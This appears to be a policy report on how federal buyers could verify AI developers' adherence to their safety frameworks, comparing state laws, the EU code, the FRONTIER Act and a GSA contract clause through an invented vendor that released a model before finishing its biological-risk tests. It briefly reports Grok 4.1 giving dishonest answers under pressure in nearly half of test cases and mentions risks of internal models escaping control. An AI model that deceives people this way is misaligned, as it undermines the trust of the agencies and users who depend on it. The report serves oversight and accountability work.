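# Adherence reports and executive attestation for AI vendors' safety frameworks

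## What it means to report on and sign for a safety framework

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states how it assesses its models for severe risks, such as help with building biological weapons, and what it does to limit those risks. Developers began publishing these documents voluntarily in September 2023. Sixteen companies agreed to publish one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and by December 2025 twelve companies had done so, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. OpenAI calls its document the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic calls its the Responsible Scaling Policy, and California's statute uses the term "frontier AI framework".

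Several of these developers sell to the US government. An agency that relies on their models has reason to ask whether they follow their safety frameworks. A developer can send the agency regular reports on its conduct, and a senior executive can sign those reports and face legal consequences if they are false. Alternatively, an outsider can inspect the developer's conduct.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that the change also covers the abbreviations, with "SI" replacing "AI". Researchers reserve "superintelligence" for systems that outdo people at every mental task,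 so this report uses "AI" throughout.

### What a framework contains

METR found nine elements that recur across the twelve documents. Nine companies define capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk unless the developer added protections. Eleven describe how they secure a model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run the model elsewhere. All twelve describe safeguards on the models they release, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. Nine state when or how often they run their tests.

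In the version of its Preparedness Framework that METR compared, OpenAI makes a typical commitment not to deploy models that reach its "High" capability threshold "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized". In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it could give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat.

To check whether OpenAI kept this commitment for a given model, someone would need to know whether the model reached High, what safeguards OpenAI had built, and whether they were working on release day. Comparing dates mostly settles the last question. The first two require judgement, and the word "sufficiently" lets OpenAI decide how much is enough.

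### Why a buyer cannot see whether the developer keeps it

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) sorts the evidence a reviewer could use into four kinds. Structural evidence covers how a company intends to govern itself, and includes organisation charts and published documents. Procedural evidence consists of internal reports and system documentation, and operational evidence comes from sources such as staff interviews. Technical evidence comes from the models, monitoring systems and code.

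A customer usually has little beyond the structural kind. It can read that tests come before release, and it can read the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to describe the model's test results and limits, but it has no access to the test log or the email approving the launch.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes external assessments of compliance with frameworks as limited so far, partly because most frameworks are recent, little information is public and no standardised external audit exists. It also cites a study that found companies fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. That finding is a reason not to assume that vendors adhere to their frameworks, but it isn't evidence about any particular vendor.

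Vague wording adds to the difficulty. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the twelve documents as they stood in 2025 against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Most companies qualified their most serious actions, including a pause in development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". A company can do almost anything without violating a statement that it "may consider" a pause. The scores rate only the documents, not how the companies behaved.

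Frameworks also change, and Stelling and colleagues found revisions that made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification. A buyer therefore has to know which version was in force on the relevant date, and may not notice changes to the text without a change log.

Homewood and colleagues also point out that the people who carry out a framework know things that senior managers, the board and most other employees do not. On this account, the executive whose signature the government would want cannot easily see what those people know.

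### Adherence and adequacy

Adherence is whether the developer did what its framework requires. Adequacy is whether following the framework would keep the risk acceptable. Homewood and colleagues treat checks on the two as separate, as does the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the House of Representatives. According to King's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, a developer with more than $50 million in revenue over three years and at least $1 billion in development costs would have to hire an outside auditor to certify that it follows its own framework. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would face a harder examination, in which a licensed verifier judges every six months whether the framework and the practices behind it are adequate.

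King, who supports the bill, compares checking adherence to glancing at a student's work to confirm it answers the question, and checking adequacy to the slower task of judging the argument. The comparison seems right for a commitment with a date or a number, but it is too optimistic for "sufficiently minimized", because the checker must first decide what the words require. Homewood and colleagues warn that without this step, a review may become box-ticking against commitments vague enough to cover a wide range of conduct.

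A developer can adhere fully to a framework that requires very little. The August 2025 Risk Management Framework of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, covered two categories of risk, malicious use and loss of control (xAI, 2025). The LessWrong forum post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes xAI's misalignment condition for releasing a model as "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". MASK is a benchmark that measures how often a model under pressure contradicts the answers it gives without pressure.

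Three months later xAI released Grok 4.1. The Decoder's article *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* reported that, according to xAI's model card, the model scored 0.49 with reasoning and 0.46 without, compared with 0.43 for Grok 4. Both Grok 4.1 scores were under the limit of 0.50. An xAI executive could have truthfully signed a statement that Grok 4.1 met this condition, even though the model gave dishonest answers in nearly half the test cases.

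The LessWrong post also objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophic misalignment. If so, even a much stricter limit on the same test would not have made the condition adequate. The one-in-two limit comes from the 2025 framework, and xAI (2026) has since issued a newer one.

xAI's condition is better drafted than OpenAI's because it sets a number that anyone with the score can check. A buyer who asks only about adherence will get the clearest answers from commitments like this one, however much or little they do for safety. The law doesn't fill that gap. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a paper from the advocacy group ARI, objects that no current law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks.

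### Vendor A

The worked example is an invented company, Vendor A, which develops AI models and sells them to a federal agency. In its safety framework, Vendor A promises to complete a set of biological-risk tests before every release. It released one model on schedule before finishing the tests, which it completed nine days late.

That is a deviation, a case in which a developer did not do what its framework required at the time. The facts are few and nobody disputes them, but outsiders cannot see them. The agency can read the commitment and has the model, and it may eventually see the test results, but it would have nothing showing when the tests ended.

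The deviation is also weak evidence of how Vendor A compares with its competitors. If Vendor A had written that it "may conduct biological-risk tests as appropriate", it could have released the same model on the same day with no deviation to report. A buyer who only counts deviations will favour the vendor with the vaguest framework.

### Reports, attestations and audits

The simplest way for Vendor A to tell the agency what happened is an adherence report, a periodic account of whether the company followed each commitment in its framework. A good report would have an entry for the biological-risk tests, giving the release date, the completion date and the nine days between them. The report comes from the company as a whole, so if that entry is missing, the agency may never learn who left it out.

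The value of an adherence report depends on the records behind it. Germer (2026) writes in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without contemporaneous records and independent verification. For example, the date Vendor A reports for completing its tests is better supported if staff logged it when the tests ended than if someone reconstructed it from memory ten months later.

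An attestation is a signed statement by a named person that something is true, with legal consequences for that person or the company if it is false. Vendor A's chief executive might sign a statement that the company followed its framework throughout the year except for the deviations listed. (Accountants also use "attestation" for an independent examiner's opinion on someone else's claim.) Signing gives the executive a strong reason to find out whether the report is right before it is released, though the signature adds no facts to the report.

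The published scores for Grok 4.1 showed that dishonesty had risen since the previous model. A signed statement that the model met the limit would have been true of both models, so a reader who saw only that statement would have missed the rise. An attestation without a report can therefore leave a buyer knowing less than an unsigned table of scores would.

It is unclear who at an AI company should sign. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on whether they had a dedicated executive risk officer, and the median was 0%. Only Anthropic described a similar post in detail. Whoever signs will probably rely on statements from lower-level managers, who know the facts.

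In an audit, someone outside the company examines the evidence and gives an opinion. Homewood and colleagues prefer "review" for a voluntary check against a company's own policy, and keep "audit" for more formal checks, often against a legal duty, that give a higher level of assurance. This report uses "audit" for both and states the degree of formality where it matters. An auditor at Vendor A would compare the test log with the release record and find the nine days whether or not anyone had mentioned them.

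It would find them only if the tests fell within its scope. Desai (2026), the CEO of Schellman, which sells such assessments, lists what a buyer should want to know about one: who did the work, whether they had the expertise, which safeguards they examined and what they left out. She adds that the assessor needs access to enough evidence and the freedom to report bad news. Her questions are sound despite her commercial interest. Buyers have reason to ask them because, as Homewood and colleagues point out, auditors want to keep large clients and may be too lenient with them.

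Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI endorsed part of this in the White House accord they signed on 29 September 2026. The accord provides for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. None of these four layers calls for an executive to sign for the company's adherence. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* stresses that the accord is voluntary and has no penalties.

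The usual model for executive attestation is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Investors had relied on what companies reported about themselves, and executives could claim not to have known that the reports were false. The Act made chief executives and chief financial officers sign for each periodic report. It also put the controls behind the numbers under scrutiny.

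A finance chief signs for accounts that follow rules written by an outside board, whereas Vendor A's executive would sign for conduct under a framework that Vendor A wrote and can rewrite. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026), a law professor at Berkeley, says AI oversight lacks a common written standard and auditors who verify that each developer met it. Without a standard, he argues, inspectors have nothing to inspect against. A signature has the same weakness, although it can still establish whether a vendor told the truth about its own promises.

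### The federal buyer

"The government" is several people with different powers, and a report that serves one of them may be useless to another.

| Who | Part in the purchase | Decisions open to them |
|---|---|---|
| Contracting officer | Holds the legal authority to bind the government to a contract | Put a reporting duty in the contract; award it or not; demand an explanation; extend, change or end the contract |
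| Programme office | Needs the system, uses it and watches its performance | Adopt a new release, stay on the old one, restrict the tasks, or stop using it |
| Agency lawyers | Interpret the contract and the vendor's statements | Advise whether the vendor is in breach; refer a suspected false claim to the Department of Justice |
| Inspector general | Independent watchdog inside the agency | Open an audit or investigation; subpoena records; refer a case to prosecutors; report to the agency head and Congress |

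Vendor A's late tests matter differently to each of these offices. The programme office has the most urgent interest. For nine days its staff may have been using a model that had not been through the biological-risk tests. If they had known, they could have stayed on the previous version. A year-end report comes too late for that decision. The programme office cannot change the contract itself, so it has to ask the contracting officer if it wants earlier warning.

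The contracting officer considers the vendor's conduct over a longer period. Federal contracts often run for a base year with options to extend, and the option date is a natural time to review that conduct. The officer is rarely an AI specialist and will want to know whether the nine-day delay is a breach, whether it has happened before and what Vendor A has changed since. Ending a contract over a single late test would be drastic, particularly if the agency depends on the system.

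The lawyers first ask what Vendor A told the government. If it never promised the agency that it would follow its framework, the late tests may not breach the contract. If an executive signed a statement that all tests had finished before release, the lawyers would consider whether that false statement violated the False Claims Act, which penalises knowingly false claims for government money. The inspector general probably would not open a case just because tests finished nine days late, but might if an executive had signed a statement denying it. The inspector general also has the power to obtain the test log.

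For simplicity, Vendor A sells directly to the agency in this example. Agencies also buy AI models through cloud companies and resellers, and the developer may then have no contract with the government. The contracting officer can still demand an account of the framework, but must ask a reseller that has never seen the test log.

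## Reports that laws and contracts already require from AI developers

If the contracting officer learns months later about Vendor A's late biological-risk tests, they may ask whether the company already had a duty to tell anyone about the delay. Several laws require large AI developers to file reports, but most of these go to regulators or the public. Since October 2026, companies that sell language models through the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared contracts for federal agencies, have also had to send notices to the contracting officer. Those notices concern government data.

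California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. Developers that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI report to the European Commission's AI Office. The FRONTIER Act is still a bill, the White House accord is voluntary, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has only proposed its system of quarterly filings. The table shows the status of each as of late October 2026.

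| Instrument and status | Contents of the reports | Recipient | Timing | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California: in force | Framework; report on each new model; risks from internal use; incidents | Public; state Office of Emergency Services | At release; every three months; incidents within 15 days | None |
| RAISE Act, New York: from January 2027 | Framework; report on each new model; incidents | Public; office in the Department of Financial Services | At release; incidents within 72 hours | None in the governor's announcement |
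| SB 315, Illinois: from January 2027 | As in California, plus an outside audit | Public; state emergency management agency | At release; audit every year from 2028 | None in the official summary |
| EU code of practice: binds signatories | Framework; report on each model; serious incidents | AI Office | Framework within five business days; model report by release; incidents within 2 to 15 days | None |
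| FRONTIER Act: bill | Framework; report on each new model; audit; risks from internal use; incidents | Public; Commerce Department; attorneys general | At release; audit every year; internal use every three months | Outside auditor or verifier |
| GSAR 552.239-7001: in force | Violations of the clause; data incidents; model changes | Contracting officer | 72 hours for violations and incidents; 30 days before a model change | None from an executive |
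| White House accord: voluntary | Internal controls, with inside and outside checks | No enforceable duty | No enforceable duty | None |
| ARI's blueprint: proposal | Automation of AI research | Federal regulator, in confidence | Every quarter; major changes within four business days | None, but the developer names a responsible officer |

### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a level only the largest training runs reach. These developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. By the day they release a new model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and any other steps they took under the framework. They must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any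 assessment of the risks from their internal use of their own models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they give the office in writing.

Although they resemble adherence reports, the quarterly summaries describe risk rather than whether the developer followed its framework. A developer could report how likely an internal research model is to escape its control without mentioning whether it ran the framework's tests on time. The summaries also go to an emergency-management office that has no role in buying the model for a federal agency.

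The release report would have helped the agency more. It was due while Vendor A's biological tests were still running, so an honest report could not have included their results, and anyone who compared it with the framework might have noticed the gap on the first day. An agency can make this comparison without a new rule, but it works only if the report covers each test separately, and SB 53 requires only summaries.

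SB 53 also bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they comply with their frameworks. The ban covers any statement, including blog posts and sales letters as well as the release report, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, and the same penalty applies if a developer fails to comply with its own framework.

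Vendor A would therefore have broken California law by releasing the model early, even if it never made a false statement. But SB 53 would not have required it to report the violation. Developers must report a "critical safety incident", such as the theft of model weights or a loss of control over a model, within 15 days, and a late test does not qualify. Without a tip from an employee, the attorney general might never learn of the violation.

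The law requires a large developer to give staff who work on these risks an anonymous internal reporting channel. At least once a quarter, the developer must share their disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors, though executives do not have to sign anything. An executive whose staff had complained about the early release would then find it hard to claim ignorance.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to follow California's law closely. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its reporting rules differ from California's most clearly in how quickly developers must report. According to Hochul's announcement, developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and those that fail to file reports or make false statements face penalties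 of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The new oversight office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The department's cybersecurity rules already require those companies to file a yearly statement that either certifies material compliance with the rules or acknowledges where the company did not comply. The highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer must both sign it. This statement is close to the certificate a buyer of AI might want, and the new office will have colleagues with years of experience handling such filings. Hochul's announcement included no similar requirement for AI developers.

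Illinois adds outside audits in SB 315, which passed the state House 110 to 0 and cleared both chambers on 29 May 2026, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Starting in 2028, large developers will have to undergo an independent third-party audit every year and publish the results. They must also send the state periodic summaries of the risks from internal use, report incidents and file a disclosure statement.

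An Illinois auditor would probably catch Vendor A's nine days, though perhaps a year after the release. A buyer could make only limited use of the finding, because the Act exempts some of the information from the state's freedom-of-information law. The Act also creates no private right of action, so a customer that relied on a misleading report could not sue under it.

### The EU code of practice

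The EU code has a chapter on safety and security for developers of the most capable models. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Signatories send the AI Office their framework, and each later version, within five business days of confirming it. Every update needs a version number, a date and a changelog that explains the change.

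Signatories must also give the AI Office a report on each model by the time they put it on the market. They can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if they act in good faith and send an interim version on time. Vendor A's nine days would fit within that limit, but the extension applies only to the report, and the developer must still finish assessing the risks before release. Deadlines for reporting serious incidents range from two days for a grave disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

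The closest requirement to an adherence report in any of these instruments is in the chapter on keeping frameworks up to date. At least once every 12 months, signatories must assess whether they adhered to their framework, including any instances of non-adherence, the reasons for them and the corrective measures. Under this requirement, Vendor A would have had to record and explain the nine days.

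However, it might not have had to show the explanation to anyone. The five-day deadline applies to the framework and its updates, and a developer may keep the yearly assessment internal until the AI Office asks for it. The code gives customers, including governments, no right to see the assessment. Under the chapter, a developer is expected to make members of its management responsible for managing these risks, but they do not have to sign the assessment.

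### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would require an annual audit of whether developers adhere to their frameworks. Developers would have to give the auditor timely access to all the records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the audit, and could not make the fee depend on the result. The auditor's report would have to state whether the developer "substantially complied" with its framework, describe any material deviations and the rationale for them, and recommend improvements. The bill is unusually specific about signatures, requiring the lead auditor to sign to certify the results.

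An auditor with the test log and the release record would quickly find the nine days when Vendor A's model was public but its tests were unfinished. Deciding whether to report them is harder, because the bill does not define a material deviation. One auditor might reason that nine days is short and that the company did finish the tests. Another might reason that the public had access to a model that nobody had fully tested for whether it could help with biological weapons. The bill's wording adds to the doubt because it asks for "a description of material deviations" and then for "an explanation of any deviation", which a strict reader could take to include immaterial ones.

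The requirement to explain the rationale is valuable to a buyer because a log alone doesn't show whether a delay happened because a laboratory's equipment failed or because the sales team had already announced the date. A contracting officer would treat those two cases very differently.

The developer has 30 days after receiving the audit report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the Commerce Department, the US Attorney General and those state attorneys general who have opted in. Agencies that buy the model are not among these recipients, so they would read the public version. If Vendor A had released its model just after one audit ended, the agency might have waited more than a year for the next report.

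The public record could lag further for models in classified or other sensitive use. A developer that supplies a model under confidentiality obligations, for security or national security reasons, can delay publishing its release report until it deploys the model elsewhere, but it must send the report to the Commerce Department in the meantime.

For the very largest developers, the licensed verifier's six-monthly report on adequacy comes with a fuller certification. The verifier's lead partner certifies that the report is accurate and omits nothing material, that the verifier was qualified and free of conflicts of interest, and that the work followed the regulations. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier in writing how it will respond to the recommendations, and the verifier then signs an opinion on whether that response is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the assessment, the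 developer sends the Commerce Department its own report, which includes the verifier's finding on whether the developer conformed to its framework.

The 74-page bill never requires an officer of the developer to sign anything. It does require auditors to assess whether the developer has designated senior staff to implement the framework and given them enough power to do it. Developers must also register with the Commerce Department and name a contact person for inquiries.

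Under the bill, executives could be punished personally in one situation. If the Secretary of Commerce issued an emergency order restricting a model because it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, anyone who wilfully violated the order, or directed someone else to, could go to prison for up to ten years. The bill sets no personal penalty for an executive who misstates whether the company followed its framework.

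Its rule on false statements is also narrow. It forbids a developer from knowingly making an inaccurate statement or conveying a false impression in the report it publishes when it releases a model. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The report must cover each risk assessment under the framework and its results. The rule would apply if Vendor A had listed its biological tests as complete. But if Vendor A had left them out, the attorney general would have to argue that the omission conveyed a false impression, which seems possible but far from certain.

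The rule does not cover the quarterly summaries on internal use, the incident reports or what a developer tells its compliance auditor. Separate provisions set penalties of $10,000 a day for false information in the registration statement and up to $1 million per violation for material misrepresentations or omissions in the very largest developers' reports on their assessments. General federal law covers some of the remaining statements, because it is already a crime to knowingly lie to a federal agency about something material. Nothing in the bill prohibits a misleading press release about adherence.

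The bill requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so a developer that failed to follow its own framework would violate the bill. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and each day a violation continues counts separately. If a court counted all nine days, Vendor A could owe up to $9 million for the late tests. By comparison, a false sentence in its release report would add one violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million.

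The people who do sign would risk little. The penalties for breaching the audit provisions fall on the developer, and the compliance auditor needs no licence, so it has none to lose. A verifier could lose its licence. The bill forbids verifiers from knowingly making material misrepresentations but sets no fine for doing so. It also shields them from lawsuits over catastrophic harm from models they assessed, unless their own wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury.

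ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026, objects to that sort of protection. ARI accepts that limited protection might help start a market for verifiers, as long as government examiners check the same things, but wants it to shrink once the public depends mainly on the verifiers' work. That seems the better view for a buyer, who can rely most on an auditor's signature when the auditor has something to lose.

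The bill would also displace the state laws by barring states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Representative Lori Trahan's office gives SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws the bill targets. California's ban on misleading statements about compliance, which covers any statement to any audience, would probably be displaced too, and the federal rule replacing it would mainly cover release reports. States could still set their own terms for the AI systems they buy.

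### The GSA clause

Of the rules in force covered here, only GSAR 552.239-7001 requires a vendor to report its own violations to the contracting officer. GSA issued it on 28 September 2026, and it took effect on 19 October, according to MeriTalk. It goes into new GSA solicitations, and contracting officers can add it to existing contracts. GSA adopted it as a "class deviation", an authorised departure from the standard procurement regulations. This let the agency use the clause before the formal rulemaking, as Will (2026) explains in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

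The clause "Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems" requires a contractor to notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of obtaining actual knowledge of a material violation of the clause. Its main duties concern government data. Contractors must keep the data in approved places, separate from other customers' data, and delete it when the contract ends. They may not train models on it without express authorisation. The clause does not require a vendor to have or follow a safety framework.

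If Vendor A trained a new model on the agency's documents without permission, it would have to report this within three days of finding out, but it would not have to report a violation if it released the model without finishing the biological tests.

Even the data duties apply only when the government is buying a system in which the language model is a material feature and the model receives or produces government data, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). A contractor that uses a chatbot in its own back office falls outside the clause. Will reports that Nvidia had argued for a similar boundary in its comments on the draft, saying that obligations should follow the data.

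Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) reports that the June draft would have required notice of any known non-adherence to the clause. The final text requires notice only of material violations, so a contractor that finds a small breach can decide on its own that it need not tell the government. There is a case for the change, since a contracting officer who receives a notice for every trivial breach will soon stop reading them. But it lets contractors judge which breaches are minor, and they have the most reason to call them that.

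The "actual knowledge" standard also favours the contractor. The 72 hours start only when the contractor learns of the violation, even if a careful company would have noticed it sooner, so a company that monitors itself badly may never owe a notice. The problem is worse when the seller did not build the model. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) warns that information about incidents may first reach an outside provider, and advises contractors to arrange for it to be passed on to them. The contractor stays responsible even where it does not control the model, but a reseller that hears of a violation three weeks after the developer found it would still seem to have 72 hours to give notice.

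For that reason the clause makes contractors pass its requirements down to subcontractors that handle government data. The law firm Wiley, in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), lists the ways a contractor can demonstrate compliance, including those contract terms, records of its own checks and attestations from subcontractors. So GSA already accepts signed assurances from AI suppliers as evidence, but they cover data handling and go to the contractor, who might not show them to the agency.

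Other notices in the clause would help a buyer of Vendor A's model more. According to Legal 500, the clause requires 30 calendar days' written notice of a material change, such as adding or replacing a language model. If Vendor A meant to move the agency to its new release, the contracting officer would know a month ahead. Vendor A need not mention the biological tests in the notice, but the programme office would have time to ask whether they are complete and to stay on the old version if they are not.

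The clause also has separate rules for a decline in a system's safety or performance. These may cover a model that behaves worse than the one the agency bought. Late tests are a separate issue, because a model can perform exactly as before even if its developer skips a step. The final text is milder than earlier drafts on the quality of a model's answers. It drops the drafts' "unbiased AI principles", which came from the White House budget office's memorandum M-26-04, and calls for reasonable efforts by contractors to prioritise accuracy and objectivity.

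According to Wiley, the clause takes precedence over a contractor's own policies when they conflict. A safety framework is arguably such a policy. For instance, a developer might promise in its framework to keep and study suspicious prompts, then find that the clause restricts what it can do with prompts from a government user. The developer could not comply with both, and an agency that asked for adherence reports should expect them to include such conflicts.

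### The accord and ARI's filings

The White House accord is less useful to a contracting officer than the GSA clause. Its four layers could produce the records that an adherence report needs, but the accord is voluntary, so an agency can hold a vendor to them only if it writes them into a contract. The contract would also have to require the vendor to show the agency the results.

ARI has proposed binding duties. In May 2026 it called for safety reviews of government contractors, and its August blueprint would require developers to file reports with a federal regulator. The blueprint covers companies that have trained a model above the 10²⁶ threshold and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Government examiners would check whether a developer follows its framework. They would also check whether the framework meets federal minimum standards, which only the government would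 judge.

The filings concern one risk, the growing use of AI to do AI research. ARI singles it out because automated research could advance models faster than regulators revise their standards, and because companies hold the evidence and have reasons to keep it private. Developers would report measures that an examiner can check, such as the share of computing power used for autonomous work and the share of AI output that a human reviewed. Their own estimates, such as hours of researcher time saved, could only supplement these measures. Most of the material would stay confidential, but the part on safety and oversight would have public summaries.

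ARI takes its reporting timetable from US securities law. Listed companies file a quarterly report, Form 10-Q, and announce major events between quarters on Form 8-K, usually within four business days. Developers covered by ARI would likewise file every quarter, and within four business days of discovering a material change in how far they have automated their research. The interim filing would also have to list any safety framework responses that the change triggered, giving the government a small part of what an adherence report would cover.

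Under ARI's blueprint, developers would name an officer responsible for maintaining and implementing the framework, but that officer would not have to certify the filings. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires personal certification for each 10-Q.

People who fear punishment tend to report less, and requiring a signature can make this worse. ARI's plan does address this problem. It would penalize developers for knowingly false statements and for failing to keep records, but not for a truthful disclosure alone, and it would protect a developer that found and corrected its own error in good faith. Vendor A would have more reason to disclose its nine days under these terms than under the FRONTIER Act, where they could cost it millions. The drawback is that a regulator that learned of a serious failure from an honest filing would need other evidence, or another rule, before it could punish the failure.

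### No executive certifies adherence to a buyer

None of these instruments, in force or proposed, requires an executive of an AI developer to personally certify to a government buyer that the company followed its safety framework. Under the state laws and the EU code, a false or missing report can cost the company money, but the agency using the model is not part of the reporting process. The GSA clause gives the agency a direct channel to the vendor but does not cover the framework.

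An agency that wants such a certificate has to require it in its own contract. The GSA clause already has a recipient, a 72-hour deadline and a way to bind subcontractors, and a contracting officer could apply the same terms to the framework. The vendor can rewrite the framework during the contract, so the parties would have to agree on which version counts. They would also have to agree on what makes a departure from it material and which executive knows enough to sign.

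If it passed, the FRONTIER Act would probably still allow federal contracts to require vendors to report when their tests ended. Its limits on state law do not apply to federal contracts. It does make emergency orders the only way for a federal agency to restrict a developer's deployment of a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, and a vendor might cite that provision against an agency that refused a release over missing tests. That objection would be weak against a reporting duty, which does not restrict deployment.

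## How a periodic adherence report is built

An agency that requires an adherence report in a contract must also specify the report's contents. The most detailed option is a commitment register, a table that lists each promise in the developer's safety framework with the evidence about it and the result. The developer usually fills in the register itself, and at nearly every step it makes choices that can make its record look better than it is.

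### From framework to register

The developer first has to determine which version of its framework applies. When METR compared frameworks in December 2025, Anthropic's policy was at version 2.2. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which rates AI companies, covered version 3.0. If a framework changes during the reporting year, the report needs a dated copy of both versions, and the developer should judge each event against the version in force that day. If Vendor A rewrote its framework in June to let biological-risk tests finish two weeks after a release, its March release, which went out before those tests finished, would still count as a miss.

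The next step is to extract the commitments, which frameworks mix with descriptions and aims. The passage from OpenAI's framework quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* yields at least four rows in the register. One is the promise about deploying models that reach the High threshold. The others cover maintaining a threat model for each tracked risk category, having an internal group approve each threat model, and requiring safeguards during development for models that reach the Critical threshold. xAI's 2025 framework introduced measures that the company "may utilize", which is not a commitment and yields no row. A developer could also leave out an awkward promise by treating it as description. Quoting the exact wording in each row makes that easier to catch, because anyone can compare the register with the published framework.

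Each row then needs an owner, someone responsible for keeping the promise. For Vendor A's biological-risk tests, that would be the head of biological evaluation, who knows when the tests ended. The Future of Life Institute found that frameworks sometimes lack clear decision authority, so some rows may have no obvious owner. The developer should say so in the register, because a promise without an owner is likely to be neglected.

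The owner and the tester should agree in advance on what evidence would show that the developer kept the promise. Otherwise the owner can pick the most favourable document afterwards. Vendor A would need the log entry for the last test and the record of the release. Homewood and colleagues rate system logs and test results as highly confidential, and approval emails and request tickets as moderately confidential. The register can still give the dates of the test and the release and name the log they came from without exposing its contents.

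Someone other than the owner then tests the row. Homewood and colleagues describe reviewers testing a random set of a company's safeguards, but sampling can miss a rare failure. If one of Vendor A's six releases in a year was late and the tester checked two at random, the chance of catching it would be one in three. Comparing two dates takes minutes, so the tester should check all six. Sampling makes more sense for promises that apply thousands of times, such as reviewing suspicious conversations.

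The tester marks each promise as "met", "missed", "not triggered" or "cannot determine". "Cannot determine" is for promises that are too vague to test or have too little evidence. "Not triggered" is for conditional promises whose condition wasn't met, such as a promise to halt development if a model reaches a danger threshold. This status is the easiest to misuse, because a developer that decides the condition was never met doesn't have to act on the promise.

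When a report marks a commitment "not triggered", the row should include the condition, the measurement that bears on it and the developer's reason for thinking the condition was not met. For example, Google's framework promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode. According to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro model. Whether or not that is a good answer, a row that said only "not triggered" would have hidden the question of whether the update met the condition.

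Finally, the register notes any exceptions. If the framework lets a senior officer approve a release while one test is still running, for example, the row should name the officer and give the date of the approval. An approval given after the release counts as an explanation rather than an exception.

### Three ways to assess a commitment

Homewood and colleagues describe three ways to turn a framework into something a reviewer can grade. Applied to Vendor A, these methods could produce three different results for the same nine days.

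The method that takes the least work is to grade the vendor on each commitment as the framework words it. The reviewer can mark each commitment pass or fail, or use degrees such as "partially compliant". Readers can check the results against the published text, but grades for vague commitments are open to interpretation. Degrees leave room for leniency even when a commitment is clear. Vendor A promised to finish its tests before every release, and it ran the tests but finished them on time for only five releases out of six. It fails on a pass/fail scale, but a lenient reviewer using degrees might choose "partially compliant".

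A control framework breaks each commitment into controls, which are the policies, processes and technical measures meant to fulfill it. Homewood and colleagues give the example of keeping a model's safety case accurate after deployment. A safety case is the argument that the model is safe enough. Their five controls include naming two staff members to monitor the safety case and reviewing the threat model every quarter. For each control, the reviewer marks whether the company has implemented it, yes or no.

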